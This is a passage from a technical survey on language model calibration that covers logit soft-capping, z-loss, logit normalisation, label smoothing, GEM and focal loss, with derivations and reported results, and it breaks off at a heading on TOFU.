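A borrowed base model worked for GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions, but SupportCal requires the model's own base. Zollo and colleagues propose BASC, which needs no base model. It samples two responses to each unlabelled question and records whether the final answers agree. It then uses isotonic regression to predict the rate of agreement from the confidence in the first response. One pair of responses is weak evidence about any single question, but averaging over many questions with similar confidence gives a usable estimate. After fitting, the model needs only one response per question.

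Across 36 combinations of models and tests, BASC lowered the average ECE of the responses' token probabilities from 19.7 to 6.9 points, while a version fitted on labels reached 5.1. AUROC barely changed, from 0.655 to 0.647. A small classifier trained on the model's hidden states to predict agreement, using five responses per training question, raised AUROC to 0.708, with an ECE of 8.4 points.

BASC assumes that consistent answers tend to be correct, rather than trusting the base model. It therefore cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time. It also depends on the kind of question used for fitting. When Zollo and colleagues fitted this conversion on one set of maths problems and applied it to another, average ECE was 14.0 points, worse than the 10.1 points for the uncorrected token probabilities.

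## Limiting the size of logits inside the model

The temperatures discussed so far rescale the logits of a trained model. Developers can also restrict logits during training, so that the model never learns the very wide gaps that a temperature would later have to narrow. Soft-capping smoothly limits the size of each logit, the z-loss penalises a large softmax denominator, and logit normalisation fixes the length of the logit vector. Language model developers adopted soft-capping and the z-loss mainly to keep training stable. Smaller logits don't necessarily mean lower confidence, because softmax depends only on the gaps between them.

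### Soft-capping

Soft-capping replaces each logit z with

z′ = s · tanh(z/s)

where s is a positive constant, the cap. Near zero, tanh is almost equal to its input, and further out it levels off at 1 and −1. Small logits therefore barely change, while large ones approach s or −s without reaching it. Since tanh always rises, the order of the options stays the same.

The gaps between logits change by an amount that depends on how large the logits are. The table shows three pairs of logits, each with a gap of 20, using s = 30.

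| Logits before the cap | Logits after the cap | New gap | Confidence with two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and −10 | 9.6 and −9.6 | 19.3 | Above 99.9999% |
| 40 and 20 | 26.1 and 17.5 | 8.6 | 99.98% |
| 60 and 40 | 28.9 and 26.1 | 2.8 | 94.4% |

Softmax on its own gives all three pairs the same probabilities. After soft-capping, adding the same constant to every logit changes the model's confidence.

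Soft-capping multiplies a small gap between two logits near z by 1 − (z′/s)², the slope of the curve at that point. This factor is 1 at zero, 0.24 at a logit of 40 and 0.07 at 60, so soft-capping acts like a temperature of about 4 on closely spaced logits near 40 and about 14 on those near 60. The temperature depends on the level of the logits the model produces, which is not tied to how often its answers are right.

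During training, the gradient on each raw logit is multiplied by the same slope, so the pressure to widen gaps weakens near the cap. But the model can still widen the capped gap by shifting its logits towards zero. For example, shifting 60 and 40 down to 10 and −10 widens the capped gap from 2.8 to 19.3.

A cap of 30 also allows overconfidence. Two logits can still differ by as much as 60, while a gap of 6.9 is enough for 99.9% confidence between two options. In a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens, a gap of 17.0 is enough for 99% confidence in one token if all the others have equal logits.

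### The cap in Google's Gemma models

*Gemma 2* (2024), the technical report on a family of open-weight models from Google, reports capping output logits at 30 and attention-layer logits at 50. Attention layers use a separate softmax to set the weight of each earlier token. According to *Methods of improving LLM training stability* (2024), very large attention logits can put almost all the weight on one token and make training diverge. Capping attention logits addresses this problem but does not limit the output logits, from which people read confidence.

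Google replaced soft-capping with QK-norm in Gemma 3 (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). QK-norm normalises the query and key vectors, whose product gives each attention logit. Google's *Gemma explained* credits the change with better accuracy and faster processing. QK-norm does not bound the output logits, and Google DeepMind's documentation for *gm.nn.Gemma3_4B*, the 4-billion-parameter model, lists the caps on both attention and output logits as switched off.

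Gemma 4 seems to cap its output logits again. The architecture section of the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists QK-norm but not soft-capping. But the configuration file of a repackaged version on Hugging Face sets a final cap of 30, and Kadav and colleagues had to account for a tanh curve when they shifted Gemma 4's logits.

No published test appears to compare a language model's calibration with and without a cap on its output logits. The ablations in the Gemma 2 report cover distillation, model shape and attention design, but not the cap.

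On Kumar and colleagues' causal questions, Gemma-4-31B's logit gaps were too wide even though the model probably caps its logits at 30, which suggests that such a cap doesn't prevent overconfidence. We can't tell whether the cap narrowed the gaps without comparing the model to an uncapped version of itself.

### The z-loss

The z-loss, which Google introduced with its PaLM model, acts on the overall level of the logits. It adds a penalty to the cross-entropy:

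L = −log p_y + λ (log Z)², with Z = Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here Z is the softmax denominator and λ is a small weight, usually 10⁻⁴. The penalty is zero when Z = 1 and grows as log Z moves away from zero in either direction.

Adding a constant c to every logit adds c to log Z and leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a model can remove the penalty by setting c = −log Z. For example, logits of 12 and 8 give log Z ≈ 12.02 and a penalty of about 0.014. Subtracting 12.02 from both gives −0.02 and −4.02, which reduces the penalty to zero but leaves the gap at 4 and confidence at 98.2%. When log Z is zero, each logit equals the logarithm of its token's probability, so the model can produce any distribution without a penalty, from an even spread to near certainty.

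The z-loss can still affect confidence slightly on the way there. With the penalty, the gradient on logit i becomes

∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − tᵢ + 2λ pᵢ log Z

While log Z is positive, the extra term pushes the most probable token's logit down the most, which narrows its lead. At log Z = 12, this push is only 0.0024 times the token's probability, and it disappears when log Z reaches zero. If training could set each logit freely, the final probabilities would be the same as with cross-entropy alone. A real network has to shift the logits through shared weights, which may not bring log Z to exactly zero in every context, so a small effect could remain.

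Developers use the z-loss to keep training stable. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which presents the open model OLMo 2, describes it as a way to stop the values in the final softmax from growing too large. *VectraYX-Nano* (2026), which presents a 42-million-parameter Spanish model for cybersecurity, describes it as a precaution that takes little compute and guards against instability when 16-bit arithmetic is used with a large vocabulary. *PLaMo-100B* (2024), which presents a Japanese model, reports no harm from the z-loss but leaves open whether it stabilised training. The paper also reports that the z-loss was useful for monitoring, because a bug often changed it more than it changed other losses or test performance.

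None of these reports mentions calibration when explaining why the z-loss was used. During OLMo 2's training, the developers discovered that two software implementations of the z-loss produced different gradients. In their experiments, the difference affected neither the cross-entropy nor performance on downstream tasks, though they retrained from the point of divergence as a precaution. This is weak evidence that the exact form of the penalty matters little to the model's predictions. A direct way to test the penalty's effect on calibration would be to train the same model with and without it and compare ECE and AUROC.

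### Logit normalisation

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, designed logit normalisation to reduce overconfidence in image classifiers, so their results are background rather than evidence about language models. They found that the norm of the logit vector kept growing during training, on both familiar and unfamiliar images. Once the target has the highest logit, multiplying all the logits by a number above 1 lowers the cross-entropy without changing any answer.

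Their loss removes this option by replacing the logit vector z during training with

u = z / (τ‖z‖)

where ‖z‖ is the length of z (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and τ is a positive constant. The vector u always has length 1/τ. Ordinary cross-entropy then applies to u.

Multiplying z by 10 also multiplies ‖z‖ by 10, so u and the loss stay the same. At τ = 1, logits of 3 and −1 become about 0.95 and −0.32, and so do logits of 30 and −10. The network can lower its loss only by changing the ratios between the logits.

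The fixed length also limits the gap between any two options a and b. For any two numbers, (uₐ − u_b)² is at most 2(uₐ² + u_b²), and the two squares together cannot exceed the squared length, 1/τ². Hence

uₐ − u_b ≤ √2/τ

The gap reaches this limit when uₐ = 1/(√2τ), u_b = −1/(√2τ) and all other entries are zero. At τ = 1, confidence in a two-option question cannot exceed 80.4%.

With K options, the top logit can lead all the others at once by at most √(K/(K − 1))/τ, which is below √2/τ when K exceeds 2 and close to 1/τ when K is large. With ten options and τ = 1, this limits confidence to 24%. Wei and colleagues use a simpler bound based on a gap of 2/τ, which would allow 45%. They recommend a τ well below 1 because a tight limit makes training difficult, and their default for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, was 0.04. That value allows near certainty during training, so the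 main benefit is that the model can no longer reduce its loss just by scaling up its logits.

A comparison with a direct penalty on logit length shows why making logits small isn't enough. The table gives average logit lengths for CIFAR-10 images and for unfamiliar images (photographs of house numbers). AUROC here measures how well confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar images, rather than right from wrong answers, and is averaged over six sets of unfamiliar images.

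| Training loss | Length, familiar | Length, unfamiliar | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.80 | 10.91 | 0.916 |
| Cross-entropy with length penalty | 1.90 | 1.74 | 0.733 |
| Logit normalisation | 1.48 | 0.49 | 0.969 |

The penalty and logit normalisation both made the logits much shorter. The penalty shortened them by a similar factor for all images and made confidence less useful for detecting unfamiliar images. Logit normalisation left the logits of familiar images three times as long as those of unfamiliar images. These lengths are for the raw logits, which the researchers used at test time without normalising.

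Other methods normalise the logits differently. *The Z-loss* (2016) subtracts the mean logit and divides by the standard deviation, so despite its name it is closer to logit normalisation than to the penalty on log Z. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) normalises the logits of trained classifiers, which amounts to giving each input its own temperature. It also subtracts the mean first, so the result depends only on the differences between logits and can be calculated from the softmax probabilities.

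However, normalising at test time can erase information. In a two-option question with a gap of g between the logits, subtracting the mean leaves g/2 and −g/2, a vector of length g/√2. Dividing by τ times that length gives a gap of √2/τ, whatever g was. Every question then has the same confidence, so confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. With more options, normalising preserves the relative sizes of the gaps but still removes their overall size.

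### When a limit compresses confidence

Suppose three groups of two-option questions need logit gaps of 1, 3 and 5 between the options to give calibrated confidences of 73%, 95% and 99%. If a model divides every gap by 5, the gaps become 0.2, 0.6 and 1, and confidence falls to 55%, 65% and 73%. The model is underconfident, but a temperature of 0.2 restores the right values. If the model instead caps every gap at 1, all three groups get 73%, and no temperature can separate them. A narrow range is therefore harmless if the gaps still vary with the chance of being right and someone rescales them afterwards.

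Wei and colleagues' image classifiers behaved like the first case. The table gives their ECE in percentage points before and after temperature scaling.

| Test set | Training loss | Raw ECE | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 3.20 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | Logit normalisation | 66.95 | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 11.69 | 2.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | Logit normalisation | 70.45 | 1.67 |

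On its own, logit normalisation replaced mild overconfidence with severe underconfidence. The CIFAR-10 classifier was right about 95% of the time, so an ECE of 67 points implies an average confidence of about 28%. That is close to the maximum, because ten logits with a total length of 1.48 can give a confidence of at most 35%. Fitting a temperature then made calibration slightly better than with ordinary cross-entropy.

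Fixed bounds pose a further difficulty for language models, which use the same logits to choose between a few answers and to choose from the whole vocabulary. To keep confidence in a two-option question at or below 95%, soft-capping would need s ≈ 1.47, which limits every gap between logits to 2.94. Against 99,999 other tokens, that gap allows a confidence of at most 0.02%, so the model could hardly produce coherent text. Logit normalisation has the same problem. At τ = 0.1, a model with 100,000 tokens can give its next token a probability of at most 18%, yet the gap between two answer options can still reach 14.1, which gives near certainty.

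A bound on the logits that is loose enough to allow fluent text is therefore too loose to prevent overconfidence in multiple-choice answers. To calibrate those answers, training has to make the gaps between logits depend on how often the model is right.

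## Label smoothing in supervised fine-tuning

With cross-entropy, the target token's probability is exactly 1, so a wider logit gap always lowers the loss on a training example. Label smoothing changes the target instead of bounding the logits. It gives the target token y slightly less than 1 and spreads the rest evenly over all K options:

L = −Σᵢ qᵢ log pᵢ, where q_y = 1 − β + β/K and qᵢ = β/K for every other option

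Here β is the smoothing rate, often 0.1. When a language model is fine-tuned this way, the options are all the tokens in its vocabulary, so K = V.

The gradient on each logit is pᵢ − qᵢ, which is zero when the model's probabilities equal the smoothed targets. At that point, the gap between the target's logit and any other is

z_y − zᵢ = ln(q_y / qᵢ) = ln(1 + K(1 − β)/β)

With β = 0.1, this gap is about 3.6 for four options and 14.0 for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. If training widens a gap beyond this value, the gradient changes sign and narrows it.

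### The same ceiling for easy and hard tokens

The loss is lowest when the target's probability is 92.5% with four options, or 90.0% with 128,000. Smoothing therefore draws the top probability towards 0.9 even when the training text always continues a context in the same way, as with many word endings. If a model also memorises its hard training examples, it gives those targets about 0.9 too. Its confidence may then be concentrated near 0.9 instead of near 1.

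Smoothing also lowers probabilities that were already right, because the smoothed loss is not a proper scoring rule. If a token follows a context with true frequency t, the loss is lowest when the model gives it probability (1 − β)t + β/K, where K is the vocabulary size. With β = 0.1 and a large vocabulary, a token that is right 70% of the time gets about 63%.

The lost probability goes to tokens that make no sense in context. If a model at the optimum sampled at temperature 1, about one in ten of its tokens would come from the even spread. A temperature of 0.5 would double the logit gap to 28 and reduce the chance of such a token to about one in ten million. A lower temperature can therefore fix text generation, but the unscaled probabilities remain too low for easy tokens.

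Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, show that spreading probability evenly across tokens poorly reflects the real alternatives. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to call software tools and looked at positions where several continuations were reasonable, such as "weight" or "mass". Ordinary SFT raised the average probability of the reference token at these positions from 0.10 to 0.94. Their method takes its targets from a copy of the model that can see the reference response, so the probability not given to the reference token goes mostly to plausible tokens. This method raised accuracy from 60.8% to 66.3%. Uniform label smoothing, tried at five rates from 0.03 to 0.20, gained at most about three points and sometimes lowered accuracy. These results concern accuracy, not calibration.

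### Why it can still affect multiple-choice answers

Minimising the smoothed loss hardly limits confidence in a multiple-choice answer. If a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens learns to answer "A" on a memorised question, smoothing gives "B", "C" and "D" the same small target as every other incorrect token, so the logit gap between "A" and each of them is also 14.0. Confidence in "A" computed over the four letters alone is then 99.9997%. On questions the model cannot tell apart, where "A" is right 70% of the time and "B" 30%, the token probabilities become about 63% and 27%, but confidence in "A" over the four letters is still 70%.

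Any benefit for such questions must therefore come mainly from how smoothing changes the network on the way to the optimum. The loss can be rewritten as

L = −log p_y + β(z_y − z̄)

where z̄ is the average of all the logits. The second term penalises the target's lead over the average token. A network can reduce this lead by shrinking its weights, which narrows other gaps as well. For example, if the average token is 25 below the target and smoothing brings this down to 14 by scaling all the logits equally, a gap of 5 between the best answer and three equal rivals shrinks to 2.8. Confidence in that answer falls from 98% to 85%. In this example, smoothing works like a temperature of about 1.8 that has been built into the weights.

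Huang, Lu and Zeng prove that the extra term in the smoothed loss is, up to a constant, within ln K of the average gap between the highest logit and the others. They also derive smoothing from a Bayesian prior that adds a fraction of an observation to every token's count.

Huang, Lu and Zeng offer a second explanation for the effect of SFT on questions outside the training data. A theorem from earlier work on vision-language models bounds out-of-domain calibration error, and the bound is looser when a model's internal features overlap more. Fine-tuning tends to make features less diverse, and they argue that label smoothing counteracts this. However, the theorem assumes a much simpler function than a transformer, and their experiments measure calibration but not feature diversity.

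### Fine-tuning Llama, Gemma and Mistral

Huang, Lu and Zeng compared base and released instruct models on MMLU. Their reliability diagrams show a shift towards overconfidence after tuning, even though the developers had used different instruction data.

Huang, Lu and Zeng isolated the effect of SFT by fine-tuning models on three public sets of instructions with example responses (Alpaca, Tulu 3 and OpenHermes), with and without smoothing at β = 0.1. They then tested the models on MMLU with five worked examples in each prompt. The table gives the ECE they reported, in percentage points, first without smoothing and then with it.

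| Model | Alpaca | Tulu 3 | OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 13.4 → 9.4 | 9.6 → 2.8 | 7.1 → 1.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.3 → 7.3 | 5.0 → 1.2 | 3.8 → 1.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 34.3 → 12.5 | 34.1 → 2.0 | 35.3 → 1.6 |

Accuracy changed by about one point at most. ECE also fell in every comparison on HellaSwag, which tests everyday knowledge, and ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The HellaSwag figures for Mistral and Gemma after training on Alpaca are identical to three decimal places in every column, probably because of a copying error.

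A follow-up, *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), reports figures for the base models as well. It uses GlobalMMLU, which contains the same four-option questions in 42 languages. The next table gives ECE in percentage points.

| Model | SFT data | Base model | SFT | SFT with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | OpenHermes | 5.1 | 31.7 | 4.4 |
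| Gemma-2-2B | Tulu 3 | 5.1 | 18.5 | 4.3 |
| Mistral-7B | OpenHermes | 4.1 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Tulu 3 | 4.1 | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | OpenHermes | 2.3 | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Tulu 3 | 2.3 | 7.3 | 3.8 |

SFT alone can therefore harm a base model's calibration on questions unlike its training data. Calibration worsened by 1 to 5 points for the two larger models, far less than Proskurina and colleagues found for the released Mistral instruct model on English MMLU. The tests differ, but the contrast is consistent with the earlier evidence about DPO.

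Fine-tuning also worsened calibration in languages outside the SFT data. In Yoruba, it raised confidence without changing accuracy. Label smoothing visibly reduced this overconfidence, even though the training data contained no Yoruba examples.

Smoothing helped less on MMLU-ProX, a harder test with up to ten options in 29 languages. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B's ECE only from 15.9 to 15.3 points when the model was tuned on OpenHermes, and from 16.3 to 14.8 when it was tuned on Tulu 3. The model's ECE was 14.3 before any tuning. Mistral's ECE improved slightly even with ordinary SFT, from 15.0 to about 13.

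Both studies compare training with and without label smoothing. A useful third case would be ordinary SFT followed by fitting a single temperature, because smoothing may work largely by shrinking all the logits. Smoothing needs no labelled questions from the test task, but after training, its effect is harder to adjust than a temperature.

### Lower confidence or better discrimination?

The main measures in these experiments are accuracy, ECE and root-mean-square calibration error, which gives more weight to large errors. None of them measures discrimination. After training on OpenHermes, Gemma-2-2B answered only 37% of GlobalMMLU questions correctly. Smoothing raised the average entropy of its answers from 0.95 to 1.67, apparently in bits, where the maximum for four options is 2. This brought confidence closer to the average accuracy, which lowers ECE whether or not discrimination improves.

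Research on other classifiers gives reason to doubt that smoothing improves discrimination. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) compares the gradients of the smoothed and ordinary losses. If the top option is right with true probability a, smoothing adds β(a − 1/K) to the gradient on its logit, where β is the smoothing weight and K is the number of options, and training pushes the logit down accordingly. Suppose a model gives two answers the same confidence, but one is right 90% of the time and the other 50%. With β = 0.1 and a large K, the extra downward push is about 0.09 for the first answer and 0.05 for the second, so the answer that is more often right loses more confidence.

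Label smoothing would not harm the ranking in a perfectly fitted model, because the smoothed targets keep the same order as the true probabilities. The ranking suffers where the model fits the data poorly, which is likely on questions outside the training data.

Xia and colleagues trained image classifiers on photographs, with and without label smoothing, and evaluated them on a mixture of photographs and sketches. Among the 10% of predictions with the highest confidence, 1.8% were wrong without smoothing, 5.2% with smoothing of β = 0.1 and 10.0% with β = 0.3. Smoothing improved overall accuracy, so the extra errors came from worse ranking of predictions by confidence. Normalising the logits at test time reversed most of this decline, because wrong predictions had larger logits than correct ones with the same confidence.

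*MaxSup* (2025) traces the problem to the part of the penalty z_y − z̄ that acts when another option has a higher logit than the target. This part pushes the target further below that option, which makes the model more confident in its mistake. When the target already has the highest logit, the penalty narrows its lead over the others. Removing the harmful part raised accuracy slightly in one comparison, from 75.91% to 76.12%. Selective smoothing, the loss used to train ATS, avoids the same problem by flattening the distribution only when the top token is wrong.

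Whether smoothing harms ranking in fine-tuned language models is still an open question. Computing AUROC for the models in the tables above would be a simple test.

### Smaller Llama models and a floor on entropy

Huang, Lu and Zeng fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 8, 3 and 1 billion parameters on the same instructions. Label smoothing clearly improved the calibration of the 8B model, but helped the 3B model less and the 1B model least. They present the results for the two smaller models only as charts. Judging by the scales, the 1B model's calibration errors were below about 8 points even without smoothing. That left little error to remove, but this can't fully explain the small improvement, since the 8B model's error was only 5.0 points after fine-tuning on Tulu 3 and smoothing still reduced it to 1.2.

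They explain the pattern with the limit on the length of the logit vector described earlier, R = ρ√d for hidden size d. The argument has three further steps:

1. For a vector of that length, the most concentrated prediction has one high logit and V − 1 equal low ones. Setting their sum to zero gives R√((V − 1)/V) for the high logit and −R/√(V(V − 1)) for the others.
2. The widest lead over all rivals is therefore g = R√(V/(V − 1)), which is almost exactly R for a large vocabulary.
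3. Each rival has exp(−g) times the top token's probability. With m = (V − 1)exp(−g), the top probability is at most 1/(1 + m), and the entropy is at least ln(1 + m) + gm/(1 + m).

When m is small, this minimum grows roughly in proportion to vocabulary size and falls exponentially as √d increases. Huang, Lu and Zeng conclude that a model with a small hidden state and a large vocabulary has little overconfidence for smoothing to correct. Since smoothing only flattens predictions, it could also make underconfidence worse.

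The theorem's practical importance depends on ρ. The table applies the formula to the hidden sizes of the 1B and 8B models (2,048 and 4,096) with 128,000 tokens. Entropy is in nats.

| ρ | Highest probability, 1B | Minimum entropy, 1B | Highest probability, 8B | Minimum entropy, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.2% | 11.26 | 73.9% | 3.64 |
| 0.3 | 86.0% | 2.05 | 99.94% | 0.012 |
| 0.4 | 99.8% | 0.034 | Above 99.999% | 0.00003 |

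Hidden size matters a great deal when ρ is 0.2 or 0.3 but hardly at all once ρ reaches 0.4. Huang, Lu and Zeng do not report ρ for any real model, but a rough estimate puts it far above this range. An output matrix of this size with independent random entries of typical size 0.02, a common starting value, would stretch some vectors by a factor of about 8. The entries of the hidden state are usually around 1 in size, so the product ρ would be at least 8. The largest allowed gap for the 1B model would then be about 360, which makes the floor on entropy effectively zero.

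### Checking the explanation against the data

Gemma-2-2B is a counterexample to the proposed pattern. It has a hidden size of 2,304 and a vocabulary of about 256,000, twice Llama's, so it should be among the models least able to become overconfident. But it was the most overconfident model in both tables, and smoothing helped it most.

Huang, Lu and Zeng attribute this exception to soft-capping, which they say lowers the entropy floor. But soft-capping shrinks large logits, and under their own theorem smaller logits raise the floor, as they point out for temperatures above 1. Soft-capping may have changed how Gemma-2-2B learned, but the theorem cannot explain greater overconfidence by a lower floor.

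The first-generation Gemma-2B has almost the same hidden size (2,048) as Gemma-2-2B and the same large vocabulary, but its calibration errors in the charts are far lower and it gained much less from smoothing. The two models hardly differ in the quantities that determine the floor for a given ρ, so something else must account for most of the difference.

The theorem also concerns probabilities over the whole vocabulary, whereas these tests measure confidence over a few answers. As with the bounds in the previous section, a limit that rules out a confident next token can still allow near certainty among a few options. Even a high entropy floor would therefore not prevent the overconfidence measured on MMLU.

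Label smoothing did help the smaller Llama models less, but hidden size is probably not the reason. Smaller models may instead memorise less of the instruction data, so their gaps widen less during SFT. Researchers could test the original explanation by measuring ρ directly or by training models that differ only in hidden size or vocabulary.

### Memory and the custom kernel

Smoothing also makes the standard versions of some memory-saving training techniques unusable. A batch of 8,192 tokens with a vocabulary of 256,000 has about 2.1 billion logits, which take up roughly 4 GB at two bytes each. Standard software stores several arrays of this size while computing the loss and its gradients.

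Cut Cross-Entropy avoids this for ordinary cross-entropy by calculating the logits in small blocks. The loss at each position depends only on the target's logit and log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), so the method can update these two numbers with each block and then discard it. The smoothed loss also depends on the average of all the logits, which Cut Cross-Entropy does not calculate.

Huang, Lu and Zeng wrote a GPU program, or kernel, that keeps a running sum of the logits along with the other two numbers. To compute gradients, it recalculates the blocks and subtracts each token's smoothed target from its probability. The target is the same for every token except the correct one, so smoothing adds little work. The table compares the memory and time needed to compute the loss and its gradients for a batch of this size with Gemma-2-2B's dimensions.

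| Method | Smoothing | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PyTorch | Yes | 28,000 MB | 104.9 ms |
| Compiled PyTorch | Yes | 16,000 MB | 62.3 ms |
| Liger Kernels | Yes | 5,349 MB | 155.0 ms |
| Custom kernel | Yes | 1,164 MB | 72.9 ms |
| Cut Cross-Entropy | No | 1,164 MB | 72.4 ms |

The gradients take up 1,161 MB, so the custom kernel uses almost no additional memory. It takes about 17% longer than compiled PyTorch but uses 7% of the memory. In a test run with the 3B Llama model on Alpaca, the loss and the size of the gradients followed the same curves as with PyTorch's standard smoothed loss.

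The average logit can also be computed without a running sum. Each logit is the dot product of the hidden state and one row of the output matrix, so the average logit is the dot product of the hidden state and the average row. This adds one dot product per position, although the gradient must still reach every row of the matrix.

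## Tempered and focal losses in supervised fine-tuning

Label smoothing lowers the target probability of the correct token and spreads the difference evenly over the vocabulary. GEM, focal loss and TOFU keep the target at 1 but change how strongly each training token moves the logits. GEM and TOFU were designed to keep a model's responses varied after SFT, and focal loss comes from image recognition. All three also change the model's confidence, which may or may not improve its calibration.

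### GEM as a game

*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) objects that cross-entropy treats the response in the training data as the only acceptable one. If the training text is "I like coffee", cross-entropy lowers the logit of every token other than "coffee", including "tea", which would also have been a sensible ending. Cross-entropy also never stops moving probability to the target.

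Their method, Game-theoretic Entropy Maximization (GEM), adds a second distribution, s, that controls which tokens lose probability. The model tries to raise the log-probability of the training token and lower that of tokens drawn from s. The distribution s favours tokens to which the model gives high probability, with a bonus for its own entropy weighted by β, a number between 0 and 1. The best choice of s has a simple formula:

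sᵢ = exp(zᵢ/β) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/β)

This is the model's own distribution at a temperature of β, which is sharper than the original because β is below 1. GEM therefore needs no second network. Its loss for a target token y is

L = −log p_y + Σᵢ sᵢ log pᵢ

where training treats s as fixed at each step. The table shows how the two losses move four logits when the third token is the target.

| Loss | Token 1 (40%) | Token 2 (30%) | Target (20%) | Token 4 (10%) |
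|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.40 | −0.30 | +0.80 | −0.10 |
| GEM, β = 0.7 | −0.46 | −0.31 | +0.83 | −0.06 |
| GEM, β = 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |

At β = 0, GEM changes only the logits of the target and the most likely token, and it stops once the target is the most likely. At β = 0.7, the value Li, Chen and colleagues used, it lowers the logits of other likely tokens slightly more than cross-entropy does, and those of unlikely tokens less. If the same context had another token with a probability of one in a million, GEM would lower its logit about 1/200 as much as cross-entropy would. This protects alternatives learned in pretraining.

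Li, Chen and colleagues prove that the game has a single equilibrium if every token has nonzero probability in the data. At this equilibrium, the model minimises its KL divergence from the data distribution minus γ times its entropy, where γ = 1/β − 1, or about 0.43 at β = 0.7. Its probabilities are then proportional to the data probabilities raised to the power β.

### Why not add an entropy bonus to cross-entropy?

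A simpler way to encourage variety is to subtract γ times the entropy from the cross-entropy loss. Li, Chen and colleagues tried this and found that it raised the probability of nonsensical tokens. The resulting model inserted fragments of code and foreign words into otherwise fluent sentences.

The derivative of the entropy H with respect to a token's probability pᵢ is −(1 + log pᵢ), which grows without limit as pᵢ approaches zero. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, show that the gradient on the logits does not grow in this way. The derivative of H with respect to the token's logit zᵢ is −pᵢ(log pᵢ + H), which approaches zero along with pᵢ.

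The objection to the entropy bonus still holds, because the cross-entropy gradient on an unlikely token also approaches zero, and does so faster. Adding the two terms gives a gradient on each token other than the target of

pᵢ [1 + γ(log pᵢ + H)]

This is negative when pᵢ is below exp(−1/γ − H), so training raises the logits of all tokens below that threshold. With γ = 0.1, the weight that worked best when Li, Chen and colleagues tuned it, and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the loss on a memorised example is lowest when about 23% of the probability is spread evenly over the other tokens. Label smoothing at a rate of 0.1 spreads only 10%. GEM doesn't have this effect, because its gradient never raises the logit of a token other than the target.

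### GEM is cross-entropy on sharpened probabilities

Klypa and Cherednichenko found a simpler description of GEM. The first part of its loss is ordinary cross-entropy, so its gradient on logit i is pᵢ − tᵢ, where tᵢ is 1 for the target and 0 otherwise. For the second part, the derivative of log pⱼ with respect to zᵢ is −pᵢ, plus 1 if j = i. Since the entries of s sum to 1, the average over s is sᵢ − pᵢ. Adding the two parts cancels pᵢ:

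(pᵢ − tᵢ) + (sᵢ − pᵢ) = sᵢ − tᵢ

Cross-entropy on the sharpened probabilities, multiplied by β, is −β log s_y. Sharpening divides each logit by β, so the derivative of log s_y contains a factor of 1/β, which the multiplier β cancels. The gradient is again sᵢ − tᵢ, so the two losses train the model identically.

A developer can therefore implement GEM by dividing the logits by β before an ordinary cross-entropy loss. Suppose the right confidence on a two-option question is 98.2%, which corresponds to a gap of 4 between the logits. At β = 0.7, a raw gap of only 2.8 becomes 4 after the division. The developer uses the trained model without the division, so its confidence is 94.3%. Dividing its logits by 0.7 at test time would restore the 98.2%.

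If training could set each logit freely and ran to the optimum, GEM would give the same probabilities as training with cross-entropy and then dividing the logits by a temperature of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. But real fine-tuning makes a limited number of updates to a model that already has useful logits. Rescaling afterwards narrows every gap between logits, even in contexts that fine-tuning hardly affected, while GEM can leave those gaps close to their pretrained values. GEM also preserves unlikely alternatives during training, whereas rescaling can only shrink gaps after cross-entropy has widened them.

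With GEM, still no finite logit gap minimises the loss on memorised examples. The sharpened probability reaches 1 only when the ordinary probability does, so the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. But the gradient fades sooner than with cross-entropy, and is about an eighth as strong when the logits of two options differ by 5.

The equivalence is only approximate for Li, Chen and colleagues' experiments, because they used a version of GEM that weights tokens slightly unevenly. The weight changes slowly with the logit gap, so the difference is probably small.

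### Focal loss

Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes surer of the target:

L = −(1 − p_y)^γ log p_y

Here γ is a constant unrelated to the entropy weight above, and γ = 0 gives ordinary cross-entropy. Klypa and Cherednichenko expected focal loss to help with rare patterns in the fine-tuning data, which cross-entropy may neglect in favour of common ones.

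Differentiating both factors shows that the gradient is the cross-entropy gradient times a single weight:

g(p_y) = (1 − p_y)^γ − γ p_y (1 − p_y)^(γ − 1) log p_y

| Probability of the target | Weight at γ = 2 | Weight at γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 107% | 111% |
| 10% | 122% | 129% |
| 50% | 60% | 38% |
| 90% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 99% | 0.03% | 0.0004% |

Tokens that the model already predicts well therefore have almost no influence on training. Very unlikely tokens get slightly less weight than moderately unlikely ones, which limits the effect of mistakes in the data.

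This weighting also means that focal loss is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose A is right in 90 of 100 contexts that the model can't tell apart, and B is right in the other 10. With cross-entropy, the gradients from the two groups cancel at a confidence of 90% in A, since 90 × 0.1 = 10 × 0.9. Focal loss with γ = 2 multiplies the gradient from the 90 contexts by 0.029 and the gradient from the other 10 by 1.22, so confidence in A falls until it settles at about 69%.

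### How TOFU combines them

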